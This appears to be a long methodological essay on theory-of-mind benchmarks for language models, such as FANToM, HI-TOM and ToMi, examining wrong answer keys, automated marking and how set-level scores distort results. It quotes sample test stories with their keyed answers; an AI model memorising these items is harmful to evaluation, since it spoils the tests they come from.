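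The answer options have the same limitation. For a second-order question, both statements begin with the same outer person, so a model can choose by looking only at the inner person. *TactfulToM* avoids this by also varying the outer belief. In its questions about why someone told a white lie, the target is unaware of the real reason in both the correct option and one of the wrong ones. These two options differ only in the liar's view of the target, so a model that considers only the target can't tell them apart.

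FANToM's answer key is wrong when the person whose belief is in question is mistaken, as in an example from *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves. Nina then comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. According to the key, he believes she is unaware of it, since she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he believes she knows, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

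The model's answer is better. If Collin thinks he is talking to Elena, he thinks he is talking to someone who heard the story. The name was probably a mistake by the model that wrote the conversation, but it created the second-order false belief that the other examples lack. The answer key marks the model's answer wrong because nobody used Collin's point of view to build the key.

Three examples aren't enough to show how often this happens in the whole dataset. The way Kim and colleagues built the answer key is stronger evidence, because their method gives the outer person an accurate view of the absent one regardless of the conversation's content. The exceptions will mostly be accidents like Collin's, or cases where the outer person has missed something too. In one of their sample conversations, Hazel leaves before Alec arrives, and Alec doesn't know which funds she invests in. If a tester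 asked what Hazel thinks Alec believes about her funds, the method would produce the answer that she thinks he doesn't know, even though she has no reason to think about Alec at all.

The scores fit this account. Kim and colleagues tested six models, one of them on two dates, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The second-order belief score was higher than the first-order score in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Adding a person is unlikely to make belief tracking easier, so this result is easier to explain if the extra person makes no difference to the answer, although the two sets of questions may also differ in other ways. *TimeToM* labels the same second-order questions "third-order" in its results, so a reader could easily take them for a harder test than they are.

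### Should the model see the rules?

The best reason to show the rules is that some of them are impossible to guess. One rule bases whom a character believes on who left the workshop last, which isn't how people decide whom to believe. Without the note, one careful reader might say that Charlotte believes Aiden because people usually believe what they hear, while another might say that she trusts what she saw. Both have followed the story, so it would be unfair to mark either of them down.

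Stated rules also make mistakes easier to diagnose. In one HI-TOM answer, GPT-4 reasoned that Emma had no reason to doubt what Carter told her privately, because nobody else could hear it. The HI-TOM paper classifies this as a false causal inference, which is possible because the note ties trust to the order in which characters leave, not to privacy. If the rule had not been stated, GPT-4's explanation would only have been a different guess about whom people trust.

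The argument against telling the model the rules is that a rule can give away what is being tested. FANToM is meant to test whether a model notices that Kailey missed the talk about the dog, and telling the model that characters know only what happens where they are is a strong hint. The prompt in *PICTURE* goes further by having the model list who perceived each sentence, then answer as one of the characters using only the sentences that character perceived. This may well produce better answers, but the score no longer shows whether the model would have separated the characters' knowledge without help. That matters because people who ask a chatbot about a meeting won't normally supply a list of assumptions.

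A badly written list can also do harm. A model that reads HI-TOM's note closely has good reason to answer "crate" about Aiden and Isabella, and would be more likely to match the speaker assumption if it had not seen the note.

I think a tester should state conventions that a sensible reader couldn't infer, such as HI-TOM's trust rule, but leave the presence rule unstated if the test is meant to measure whether a model notices absences. If it's unclear whether to state a rule, the tester can run the questions with and without it. A model that fails without the presence rule but succeeds with it can work out the consequences of an absence, but doesn't do so unprompted. If it fails both times, the difficulty lies elsewhere, perhaps in finding the relevant lines or following the chain.

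Testers can also rely less on rules. Shinoda and colleagues take the correct answers from the characters' own written thoughts. A tester who wants to keep an ordinary transcript can have the characters say more. For example, if Ben came back with the tea and said, "The gym, then," nobody would need a rule to decide whether he believed Carla.

One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that some failures might come from a model following a different but defensible account of who knows what. The author agreed and suggested that tests should assess the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer. Checking the reasoning would have been enough to show that the answer key was wrong on the question about Collin and Nina.

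## Checking the answer key against careful readers

When a model's answer doesn't match the key, either one may be wrong. To find out which, someone has to read the conversation and answer the question without looking at the key. Testers have done this for only some of the questions in use, and have usually found errors in the key.

### What Gina could have believed

According to FANToM's key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself in difficult workouts by listening to upbeat songs. Gina misses Anna's real answer, about getting through CrossFit. When Gina returns, Sabrina tells her that they were discussing their most challenging workouts, then asks about playlists. Anna says she likes upbeat songs, and Gina agrees that a high tempo helps in tough workouts.

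Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write that answer from what Gina heard, but gave it no instruction for cases where the conversation didn't settle the question. The key therefore follows the rule that an absent person believes whatever answer can be drawn from what she did hear. This rule works well for Alec, who heard nothing about Hazel's investments and whom the key marks as not knowing, but less well for Gina, who heard something close to an answer.

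A stricter reader would say that Gina has a belief only if she heard something that answers the question. Anna was describing her taste in music, not how she got through a hard class. Gina's reply connects music with tough workouts, so she may well assume that Anna uses it that way, but she may also have no view. The text supports a more modest answer than the key's: Gina knows that Anna likes upbeat music when she exercises, but hasn't heard how Anna got through the hard sessions. The belief in the key isn't clearly false either, since Anna never says that she trained without music, so it could be true but incomplete.

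The weakness matters more in the free-answer version than in the two-option version. With two options, the alternative to the keyed answer is that Gina believes something Anna said only while Gina was away, so the keyed answer is clearly better. In the free-answer version, "Gina doesn't know" is a defensible answer that matches neither option.

### Three answers from the 2026 rerun

The 2026 rerun of part of FANToM includes an answer that is plainly the model's mistake. Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins the conversation afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 credited Nathaniel with knowing about the volunteering. That would follow only if people who join a group later learn everything said before they arrived, and nothing in the conversation supports that assumption.

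GPT-5.5's answer about Cash is easier to defend, but it is still the weaker one. The model left Cash off the list of people who knew what Tatianna had said because he never confirmed it. Under the presence rule he belongs on the list, and nothing suggests that he had stopped listening. The confirmation rule would also overturn answers that nobody disputes. For example, Sabrina asks Anna how she stayed motivated, but Gina walks in straight after Anna explains, so Sabrina never responds. No sensible reader would conclude that Sabrina doesn't know the explanation.

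Older models were often too cautious in the same way. In *ToMChallenges*, Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) sorted the errors in models' free-text answers to simple false-belief stories. GPT-4 made 45 errors by declining to infer what a character believed, and 33 by assuming a character knew something they didn't.

Collin greets Nina as Elena. The keyed answer assumes that he knows he is talking to Nina. The model's answer assumes that he thinks she is Elena, which fits the text better, as argued in the previous section. However, a reader who thinks the program that wrote the dialogue got the name wrong will read it as "Nina" and give the keyed answer. If the key were changed, that reader would be marked wrong, so the tester should correct the name or drop the question.

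The commenter who raised the possibility of rival readings proposed establishing which account of the participants a model has adopted, then checking whether it applied that account consistently. The commenter added that having a different account doesn't make the model correct. The proposal suits the question about Collin, but without the consistency check it could excuse almost any mistake, including the one about Nathaniel.

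Follow-up questions can provide that check. If a model answers as though Collin has mistaken Nina for Elena, it should still answer that Nina herself doesn't know about the tradition. If it requires confirmation from Cash, it should also require it from every other silent listener.

### What the FANToM checks covered

Kim and colleagues had 32 crowd workers read the conversations, with three workers assigned to each. Ten conversations received a vote for incoherence, in each case from only one of the three workers, and Kim and colleagues revised all ten. They also asked workers to verify the answers to the two-option belief questions, and removed every question set that a worker marked as wrong, about 8.6% of the total.

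The paper describes no such check for the list questions, such as the one about Cash, or for the yes-or-no questions. It refers to "the worker" who marked a set, which suggests that only one person verified each answer. The workers were also given an answer to judge, which makes it easier to accept a plausible one than if they had first worked out their own.

The workers removed 8.6% of the sets. The number of bad sets they missed depends on how careful they were. If they caught 80% of the bad sets and removed no good ones, 10.75% of the original sets were bad, and about 2.4% of the remaining sets are still bad. If they caught only half of the bad sets, again removing no good ones, about 9.4% of the remaining sets are still bad.

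The human comparison provides a second check on the key. Eleven computer science students answered 32 sets, one student per set, with the same instructions as the models. In 28 sets (87.5%), the student matched the key on every question asked. In the other four, either the student or the key was wrong, and one student per set isn't enough to tell which. Because the sample is small, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 28% of sets. The best model in the rerun matched the whole key on 67.4% of sets, so errors in the key probably explain some, but not all, of its shortfall.

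### Keys written by programs

For some tests, a program writes both the story and the answer key. This avoids the vagueness of the question about Gina, but a single mistake in the program can affect hundreds of questions.

ToMi, a 2019 test, uses short stories about people who enter rooms and move objects. Arodi and Cheung (2021), in *Textual Time Travel*, found errors in its answer key for second-order questions while investigating their own model's failures. In one story, Liam, Chloe and Hunter are in a bedroom with a pineapple in a green cupboard. Liam leaves, and Hunter then moves the pineapple to a blue pantry. The question is where Liam thinks Hunter will look for it. Liam doesn't know about the move, so the correct answer is the green cupboard, but the answer key listed the blue pantry.

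Arodi and Cheung traced the errors to the program's record of characters' beliefs, which did not update correctly when someone went into a different room or left before the object moved. The key therefore treated some false beliefs as true ones. They fixed the program and generated the test again.

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, also corrected these answers and found a problem that fixing the belief record would not solve. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard with an object in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen. Oliver then moves the object to another container, and the question is where Ethan thinks it is. The keyed answer is always the basket. They tested the story on 20 people, using different nouns. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of the answers matched the key. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only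 20% did. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, so readers could reasonably suppose that Ethan saw the apple arrive. Sclar and colleagues added sentences stating where each container was. *TimeToM* used a version of ToMi with both corrections.

Uncorrected answers were still in circulation in 2026, when You and colleagues audited several tests. They wrote a program to work out each answer from the events in the story, then compared its answers with the released ones for ToMi and ExploreToM, a newer test with program-written stories. The last row gives the HI-TOM comparison from the previous section.

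| Test | Comparison | Questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, second-order, marked "ToM" | Program and released key | 550 | 100% |
| ToMi, second-order, marked "no-ToM" | Program and released key | 1,448 | 68.0% |
| ExploreToM, location questions | Program and released key | 3,905 | 98.5% |
| HI-TOM, all orders | Two copies of the same question | 600 | 77% |

The ToMi disagreements are about 463 questions, or 23% of the second-order total. You et al. think they are the errors that Arodi and Cheung reported, and the counts support this. If all 463 are false-belief questions with true-belief answers, ToMi has about 1,013 second-order false-belief questions, which is close to the 1,036 in the test set that Arodi and Cheung regenerated.

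When two copies of a HI-TOM question have different answers, at least one of those answers is wrong. At least 138 of the 1,200 published answers are therefore wrong, so a model that always gives the same answer to both copies can match at most 88.5% of them. At fourth order, where 55 of the 120 pairs disagree, it can match at most 77%.

A program can check whether an answer key follows a set of rules, but not whether readers would accept its answers. In the story about the apple and the pantry, the basket is the correct answer under the presence rule, but most readers chose something else.

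A reader can easily spot a possible error in *ToMChallenges*. In one story, Neila finds a bag labelled "plate", opens it and discovers a vest. She closes the bag, then Juanita comes in and sees it. The question begins "After Juanita opened the bag" and asks what Juanita would expect to find in it. The keyed answer is a plate, but once Juanita has opened the bag, she can see the vest. The question probably should have described Juanita seeing the bag without opening it, as in the paper's grading instructions.

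Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 as a grader, and it reproduced their keyed answers perfectly. But their instructions to it explained how to derive those answers, so this was not an independent check. They acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test people. All three models they tested did worse on this question than on the matching one about a moved object. If the models saw the wording printed in the paper, some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

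### What agreement among readers can settle

The largest of these human checks involved BigToM, a test with generated stories in which something changes and the main character may or may not notice. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) recruited 510 people online to answer 600 of its questions. Each question received an average of about 13 ratings. The researchers kept only the 249 questions with more than 90% agreement, which allows one dissenter among 13 ratings.

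Agreement averaged 94% on questions about what someone believed after missing the change, but only 68% on questions where readers had to infer a true belief from an action. The researchers read the questions with less than 90% agreement and found that many had incoherent stories or debatable answer options.

GPT-4o answered 98% of the remaining questions correctly. The filter made the test cleaner, but so easy that it couldn't separate good models from very good ones. Some of the rejected questions may have been sound but difficult.

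This is a bigger danger with longer belief chains. You and colleagues checked the answers to their questions by hand against a record of who saw what, then gave the questions to 20 people. The participants couldn't reread the stories, and they got only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions of this type right. A rule requiring 90% agreement with the key would have removed nearly all of these questions. Low agreement is a reason to look at a question again, and readers' explanations can then show whether they lost track of the story or understood it differently.

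### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose each question has two options. A model is right on a share *a* of the questions, and the key is wrong on a share *e*. The model's answer matches the key if both are right, or if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong option. If the key's errors are unrelated to the model's, the observed score *s* is:

*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a model is right 95% of the time and the key is wrong 10% of the time, the model scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The key's errors have lowered its score by nine points. A tester who knows the key's error rate *e* can recover the true accuracy *a* from the score *s* using *a* = (*s* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), which here gives 0.76/0.80 = 0.95.

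Wrong keys pull scores towards 50%, so they raise the score of a model that does worse than chance. A model that is right 30% of the time would score 34%. Wrong keys also narrow the gaps between models. Two models that are right 95% and 85% of the time would score 86% and 78%, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to eight. When there are many options, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key, and the score is close to *a*(1 − *e*).

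The formula fails when the key makes the same mistakes as a model. In the ToMi examples that Arodi and Cheung print, the wrong answer is the object's real location, which is also what a model would say if it ignored beliefs. Suppose that this is true of all 463 disputed answers, and that "no-ToM" marks the questions where the keyed answer is the real location. The second-order scores would then be:

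| Respondent | Released key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks every belief correctly | 77% | 100% |
| Always names the real location | 72% | 49% |

The released key nearly hides the difference between the two respondents.

Errors in the answer key affect the All score differently, because it counts a set of questions only if every answer in the set is correct. FANToM builds each set around one piece of information that somebody missed, so if GPT-4 was wrong about what the person missed, the error can affect the whole set. A model that answers every question correctly still fails any set with an error in its key. If a share *e* of the sets have errors, that model's All score is 1 − *e*, or 90% when *e* is 10%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

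Errors in the answer key lower the All score more when they are scattered across sets, because one wrong answer is enough to make a perfect model fail a set. If 5% of answers are wrong and the errors fall independently, a perfect model would pass about 60% of ten-question sets (0.95¹⁰). If the same errors are concentrated in 5% of the sets, it would pass 95%. The error rate for individual questions is therefore not enough to work out the highest possible All score.

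### A procedure for disputed questions

A tester who can't check every question can draw a random sample. If 5 questions in a sample of 100 have wrong keys, the rate for the whole test is probably between 2% and 11%. The sample should include questions that models answered correctly. Arodi and Cheung found ToMi's errors by examining failures, but a tester who looks only at a model's failures will miss wrong keys that match the model's wrong answers. Correcting only the errors found this way can raise that model's score but never lower it.

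For each question in the sample, the tester can then do the following:

1. Give at least three people the conversation, the question and any rules that the model sees, but not the key. Let them reread, and let them answer that the text doesn't settle the question.
2. Ask each reader to note the lines they relied on and anything they had to assume. For Cash, one reader might write "he was there when she said it" and another "he never reacted".
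3. Compare the reasons as well as the answers. If a reader overlooked a line, point it out and ask again. If the key contradicts the text, correct it. If the conversation itself contains a mistake, as with Collin's greeting, repair it or drop the question.
4. Mark the question as disputed if readers still disagree because they are making different reasonable assumptions. Record the answer that each assumption gives.

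The readers need to see the actual questions, not just the template behind them, because replacing a hat with an apple changed people's answers to ToMi questions.

The tester can then report three scores: one using the original key, one using the rival answers for the disputed questions, and one leaving those questions out. For an All score, leaving out a disputed question means leaving out its whole set. Suppose a test has 200 two-option questions, 20 of them disputed. Model A answers 162 of the undisputed questions correctly and matches the original key on 6 of the disputed ones. For Model B, the counts are 160 and 16.

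| Disputed questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored with the original key | 84% | 88% |
| Scored with the rival answers | 88% | 82% |
| Left out | 90% | 89% |

With the original key alone, Model B appears to be four points better. The other two rows show that its lead depends entirely on how the tester settles the 20 disputed questions.

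## Marking the replies and combining them into a score

A tester with a correct answer key still has to decide whether each reply matches it, then combine the marks into a score. Marking is easy when a model picks option A or B, but FANToM also has free-text answers, lists of names and yes-or-no replies, each with its own marking method.

### Free answers

Kim and colleagues mark a free answer about Kailey by comparing it with two statements: that Kailey doesn't know the breed, and that she believes Linda has a golden retriever. SentenceBERT, a small language model, turns the answer and each statement into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. A program compares the embeddings using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and counts the answer as correct if it is closer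 to the first statement.

Every reply's embedding is closer to one statement or the other, even if the reply matches neither. "Kailey thinks it's a poodle" is wrong, but it counts as correct if its embedding is closer to that of the correct statement, "Kailey does not know the breed". Kim and colleagues warn that nonsense, such as repeated character names, can also be closer to the correct statement.

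As a check, they report a word-overlap score called token F1 for the replies that pass the distance test:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the key)

The key "Kailey does not know the breed" has six words. The reply "Kailey Kailey Kailey" shares one of them, so its F1 is 2/9, or 0.22. "She has no idea" is correct but shares none, so its F1 is 0. "Kailey does know the breed" means the opposite of the key but gets an F1 of 0.91. A tester can use a low average F1 as a sign of nonsense replies, but can't use F1 to tell whether a particular reply is right.

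A model can get a high distance score and still do poorly on other measures. In the published results, Falcon Instruct 40B, an open model, had the highest distance score on short conversations when it used step-by-step reasoning, 72.1%, while the best GPT-4 result was 66.7%. But Falcon's F1 was only 18.4, compared with GPT-4's 44.0. On the two-option version of the same questions, Falcon scored 51.7%, about what guessing would give.

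The earlier comparison of first- and second-order scores on FANToM appears to use these distance marks. In 11 of its 14 rows, the two scores average to the model's distance score. Falcon's second-order score with step-by-step reasoning was 76.3%, implausibly high for a model that was close to guessing on the two-option version. The marking may therefore explain part of the surprising second-order advantage.

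Marking by word overlap alone requires a pass mark. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) asked models what one AI agent should have realised about another. They marked the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. They set the pass mark at 0.2 when training a model, because with a higher one almost no answers passed and the model had little to learn from. They raised it to 0.4 for the final test, because long answers often shared words with the reference answer while being wrong about what the other agent knew.

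### Lists and yes-or-no answers

A list is correct only if it names everyone who has the information and nobody else. If Linda, David and Sally know the breed, "Linda and David" scores zero, as does "Kailey". Kim and colleagues found that models more often added someone who didn't know than left out someone who did. Step-by-step reasoning reduced wrong additions but increased omissions for most models. The list score can't show this change because both errors score zero.

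The rule also makes lists harder than yes-or-no questions about the same people. Suppose a model is right about each person 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will get a list involving four people right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A model can therefore score lower on lists than on yes-or-no questions without being any worse at judging who knows what.

For yes-or-no questions, a program searches the reply for set phrases. "Yes", "knows", "does know" and "true" count as yes, while "no", "does not know", "doesn't know" and "false" count as no. "She is unaware" contains none of these. "No one told Sally, but she knows" contains one from each group, so the mark depends on which the program looks for first. A program that doesn't check for whole words will also find "no" inside "knows".

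### Using a language model as the marker

The 2026 rerun of FANToM replaced these methods with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. A language model can match "She has no idea" to the key, or "everyone except Kailey" to Linda, David and Sally. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested language models that were given the correct answer and used to mark free-form answers to academic questions. Even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with a human marker nearly as well as two humans agreed with each other.

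Agreement may be lower when there is more to compare. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models list the beliefs of everyone in a story, then used another model to match each list against a key. As the marker, GPT-5 agreed with human markers on 87.8% of decisions, and Llama 3.3 70B on 75.9%. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama raised scores by 14 to 19 points for the same answers and key, but barely changed the ranking. Testers can therefore compare models scored by the same marker, but shouldn't treat a difference between two papers' scores as progress if the papers used different markers.

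A model given only the key will also reject correct answers missing from the key. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), markers of this kind wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the key was incomplete. Those questions were factual, but such a marker could likewise reject the defensible answer that Gina doesn't know how Anna motivated herself.

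Showing the marker the conversation could help, but the marker might then follow its own reading instead of the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that markers often relied on what they already knew, even when the prompt was written to prevent this. Markers have no prior knowledge of Linda's dog, but one that reads the transcript could make the same mistake the test is meant to detect, and accept "golden retriever" as Kailey's belief because it's true.

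Testers can limit these risks by using a language model only where simpler marking fails. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) describes this arrangement for HI-TOM and ExploreToM. A program first tries to match each reply to one of the allowed answers. This works for almost every reply, and the program sends the rest to a language model. It also records which method produced each mark, so a person can check the few marks that the language model gave.

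### Replies in the wrong format

A model can work out the right answer and still be marked wrong because it presents the answer badly. In their 2025 work on reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering), Kim and colleagues added formatting instructions to suit the tests. They report that scores were significantly lower without these instructions, but don't say by how much. The questions and stories were the same, so the lower scores can't be taken as a measure of belief tracking.

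Testers also differ in how they treat unreadable replies. *Jev-ToM* (2026) counts an invalid or ambiguous reply as wrong. Some of the models it covers return a probability for each option. These probabilities must add up to one, and the chosen option must have the highest. Counting unusable replies as wrong is reasonable for a model whose output feeds into other software, but it combines them with wrong answers about beliefs in the same score.

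Suppose 90% of a model's replies are readable and 90% of those are correct. Its score is 81% if unreadable replies count as wrong and 90% if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out can inflate the score of a model that often gives unreadable replies to hard questions, so the tester should report the score that counts them as wrong, along with the share of replies that were unreadable.

### Three ways to combine marks

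An average over all questions is the simplest summary, but it depends on how many questions there are of each type. Yes-or-no questions make up 56% of FANToM's questions about who knows or believes what. If a model scores 95% on those and 50% on everything else, its average is 75% over all questions, but 65% if each of the six question types, two of which are yes-or-no, counts equally. Only the belief questions can be second-order, so either average mostly reflects first-order ability.

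Kim and colleagues therefore emphasise scores that give credit only when every answer in a set is right. *All* requires correct answers to the two-option belief questions, both kinds of list question and both kinds of yes-or-no question about the same piece of information. *All\** also requires correct free-form answers to the belief questions.

All covers five question types but depends on an average of nearly 12 answers for each piece of information, or 14 for All\*. Those 12 are, on average, two two-option belief questions, two list questions and between seven and eight yes-or-no questions, which FANToM asks about each person separately.

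All\* also depends on the unreliable distance marking. Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, on part of FANToM and tested it on new topics. It scored 53.7% on All but 26.5% on All\*. Some of the extra failures were surely real mistakes, but others may have been marking errors, since one wrongly marked free answer can fail a whole set.

Each HI-TOM story has one question at every order from zero to four, and He and colleagues score the answers by *joint accuracy*. A model gets credit at third order only if it also answers the zeroth-, first- and second-order questions correctly. They argue that a model can answer a higher-order question by real reasoning only if it can answer the lower-order ones.

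This isn't always true. In the rehearsal example, Carla thinks Ben expects the library. A reader can work this out from what Carla saw, without noticing that Ben was listening through the kitchen door. That reader would wrongly say that Ben himself expects the library, and so get no joint credit, even though the answer about Carla was correctly reasoned. But a reader who always names the first room would give the same two answers, and would rightly get no joint credit.

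Joint accuracy can never rise with order, because each order adds another question the model must answer correctly. If a model gets 80% at every order, with independent errors, its joint accuracy falls from 80% at order zero to 64%, 51%, 41% and 33% at orders one to four. So a fall in joint accuracy is not evidence that higher orders are harder. Judging difficulty requires the ordinary accuracy at each order, which He and colleagues also report. It fell sharply too.

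### How much lower All is than the average

If each answer in a set has probability *p* of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting all *n* answers right is *p*ⁿ. With five answers at 93%, this is 0.93⁵, or about 70%.

| Accuracy on each answer | All, 3 answers | All, 5 answers | All, 12 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 28% |
| 93% | 80% | 70% | 42% |
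| 97% | 91% | 86% | 69% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 89% |

With 12 answers, improving from 93% to 99% on each one raises the All score from 42% to 89%. This jump can look like a sudden new ability, even though the model has improved by only six points per answer.

Errors usually aren't independent. If a model misses the moment when Kailey leaves, it may get every question about her wrong. If a model answers 100 sets of five questions and gets 93% right on each question, it makes 35 errors in total. All is 93% if the errors fall in the same seven sets, and 65% if no two fall in the same set. Independent errors would give 70%, which is much closer to the minimum than to the maximum.

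In a mixed case, a model misreads 5% of the conversations and gets all five answers wrong on each. It also makes occasional independent errors on the other conversations, so its average is 93% and its All score is about 85%. Another model with the same average could have an All score of 70% because its errors are scattered. The average doesn't show that the first model has more sets with every answer wrong, while the second has more sets with both right and wrong answers.

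The All score also can't be higher than the score for any group of questions it includes, which gives readers a quick way to check a table. For FANToM's control conversations, Kim and colleagues list GPT-4o at 45.5% on All but 17.5% on correctly answering every question about who can answer. Either one of those figures is wrong or they cover different sets.

### Should one wrong answer fail the whole set?

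The argument for All is that the questions in a set depend on the same information. If a model says that Kailey doesn't know the breed but lists her among those who do, it hasn't kept a consistent record of what she heard. All also gives little credit for luck. Someone guessing on five yes-or-no questions averages 50% but gets all five right only 3% of the time.

Complete answers matter in practice too. If Carla asks an assistant who still needs to hear that the rehearsal has moved, and the answer is right about Ben and Dev but leaves out Ann, Ann will go to the wrong room.

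The argument against All is that a failure can have many causes. The model may have misjudged what someone knew or used the wrong format, or the answer key may be wrong. Conversations with more people also have more yes-or-no questions, so their sets can be harder to pass even if the questions require no deeper reasoning. And a model can answer every second-order question correctly but still fail the set by missing one of the other questions, most of which are first-order.

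All is also a poor way to compare weak models, because they can all score near zero even when they clearly differ. In results Kim and colleagues published for 2024-era models, every model scored 2% or less on All, while scores on the two-option belief questions ranged from 9.6% to 79.2%.

Some of the reported gap between models may come from this rule. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models outscored other models by a wider margin on FANToM than on the other tests in their study. They suggest that requiring every answer of a given type to be right makes the other models' inconsistency more visible.

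The choice of score can also make the same model look nearly perfect or very poor. *XToM* (2025), a multilingual test, reports that GPT-4o scored 94% on its English belief questions adapted from FANToM. In the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 11% on All without step-by-step reasoning. The tests used different samples, and All includes the harder list questions, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole difference.

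Kim and colleagues also report how often a model's answers about a character agree across the questions about who can answer and who knows, whether or not those answers are right. In June 2023, GPT-4's answers agreed for 66.8% of characters, and it got every question about the character right for 53.2%. Reporting consistency separately is useful because a model that always answers as if Kailey knows the breed is consistent but wrong.

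### The human score of 87.5

The human score on All, 87.5%, comes from the 32 sets that the graduate students answered. They got 30 of 32 right on the belief questions and 29 of 32 on each kind of list. All their errors fell in four sets, so the All score was higher than the roughly 77% expected if the errors had been independent.

With only 32 sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%. This is probably too narrow, because each student answered about three sets, and a student who misunderstood the instructions could have failed several. Computer science graduate students may also read these conversations differently from other people.

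The students also had fewer chances to fail, because they answered the two-option belief questions and wrote the two lists but answered no yes-or-no questions. Kim and colleagues considered those redundant for people who had already written the lists. That is mostly true, since someone who has just listed Sally as knowing will rarely say that she doesn't. But models do contradict their own lists, which lowers their All scores.

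Nobody asked the students the eight yes-or-no questions in each set, so their error rate on them is unknown. If they had answered those questions too, with independent mistakes on 1% of them, their All score would have fallen from 87.5% to about 81%. With mistakes on 2%, it would have fallen to about 74%, much closer to the 67.4% that the best model scored in the 2026 rerun.

Later papers can misreport what the human score of 87.5% measures. It is the All score, and people averaged 90.6% on the kinds of questions used in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Yi and colleagues describe 87.5% as a per-question average, write that people score noticeably lower on All, and compare 87.5% with their own method's average of 80.0%. The gap to human performance should therefore be about 11 points instead of 7.5, and even that compares students' list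 answers with a model's multiple-choice answers.

The same column of their table includes 54.7% for a method from the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues. That figure is also an All score, so the newer method's 25-point lead doesn't show that it is better. Comparing the two methods would require averages for both or All scores for both.

To compare models fairly with people, testers would give both the same sets and questions and mark their answers the same way. Several people should answer each set, so that testers can tell a confusing question from one person's mistake. Until then, testers could recalculate each model's All score using only the question types that the students answered. This requires no new volunteers and would remove the largest known difference, though the human sample would still be small.

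### Marking the beliefs behind an answer

A test that asks only first-order questions can also miss second-order errors. Bawatneh and colleagues give an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers the first-order question, saying that Bob will look in the box. But when it lists everyone's beliefs, it gets Bob's belief about Alice's belief wrong. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think that Alice still believes the ball is in the box.

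OmniToM therefore requires models to list the facts of a story and each character's beliefs. In a separate task, they label beliefs from the answer key by order, truth and who has access to the information, among other things. The test has 895 short stories and 22,343 facts and beliefs, though only about 10% are second-order and 0.5% third-order.

The marker looks for matches in both directions. *Precision* is the share of the model's items that match the key, and *recall* is the share of the key's items that the model found. F1 combines the two:

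F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that a colleague, Xiao Li, occupies. All six items the model lists match the key, so its precision is 100%. The key also has six items, but the model doesn't mention that the two are colleagues, so its recall is 5/6 and its F1 is 91%. A low F1 can therefore mean that a model got beliefs wrong or only that it left out obvious facts.

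Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 for listing beliefs, 61.6%, and answered 80.7% of the ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. The two measures can rank models differently. Gemma 3 27B had the second-highest F1 but answered only 54.0% of the questions correctly. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened.

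These cases are better evidence than the F1 scores because a reader can check each one against the story. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the answer key for the scores, and its lists reached an F1 of only 72.9% against human lists on a 21-story sample. The key must therefore account for some of the gap between 61.6% and a perfect score. Scores rose by 2 to 7 points when the researchers used a key written by Mistral Large instead.

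A list of beliefs also isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. The model may answer correctly and then make a mistake in the list, or write a good list that it would not have worked out unprompted. In the rehearsal example, a tester could first ask where Carla thinks Ben believes the rehearsal is, then ask what Ben heard and whether Carla knew he was listening. If the model first answers "library" but then says that Carla knew Ben heard about the gym, it has contradicted itself, which the first answer alone would not reveal.

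## What models score on second-order questions about conversations

Few published scores cover second-order questions alone. FANToM's main score, All, combines both orders and depends mostly on first-order answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model correctly answers second-order questions such as "What does David think Kailey believes about the breed?" When researchers score the orders separately, most models do better on second-order belief questions than on first-order ones in FANToM, but every model does worse on the second-order ones in ToMATO.

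### FANToM in 2023

Kim and colleagues tested each model with the plain question and again with the added instruction "let's think step by step". The table below shows percentage scores for short conversations, with the plain score first and the step-by-step score second in each cell.

| Model | First-order belief | Second-order belief | All (orders mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Instruct 40B | 39.3 / 67.9 | 41.1 / 76.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
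| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 15.0 / 29.5 | 20.5 / 33.5 | 0.3 / 0.4 |
| InstructGPT | 15.4 / 23.9 | 19.4 / 20.5 | 0.4 / 6.2 |
| ChatGPT | 21.2 / 47.8 | 31.1 / 42.6 | 0.1 / 3.7 |
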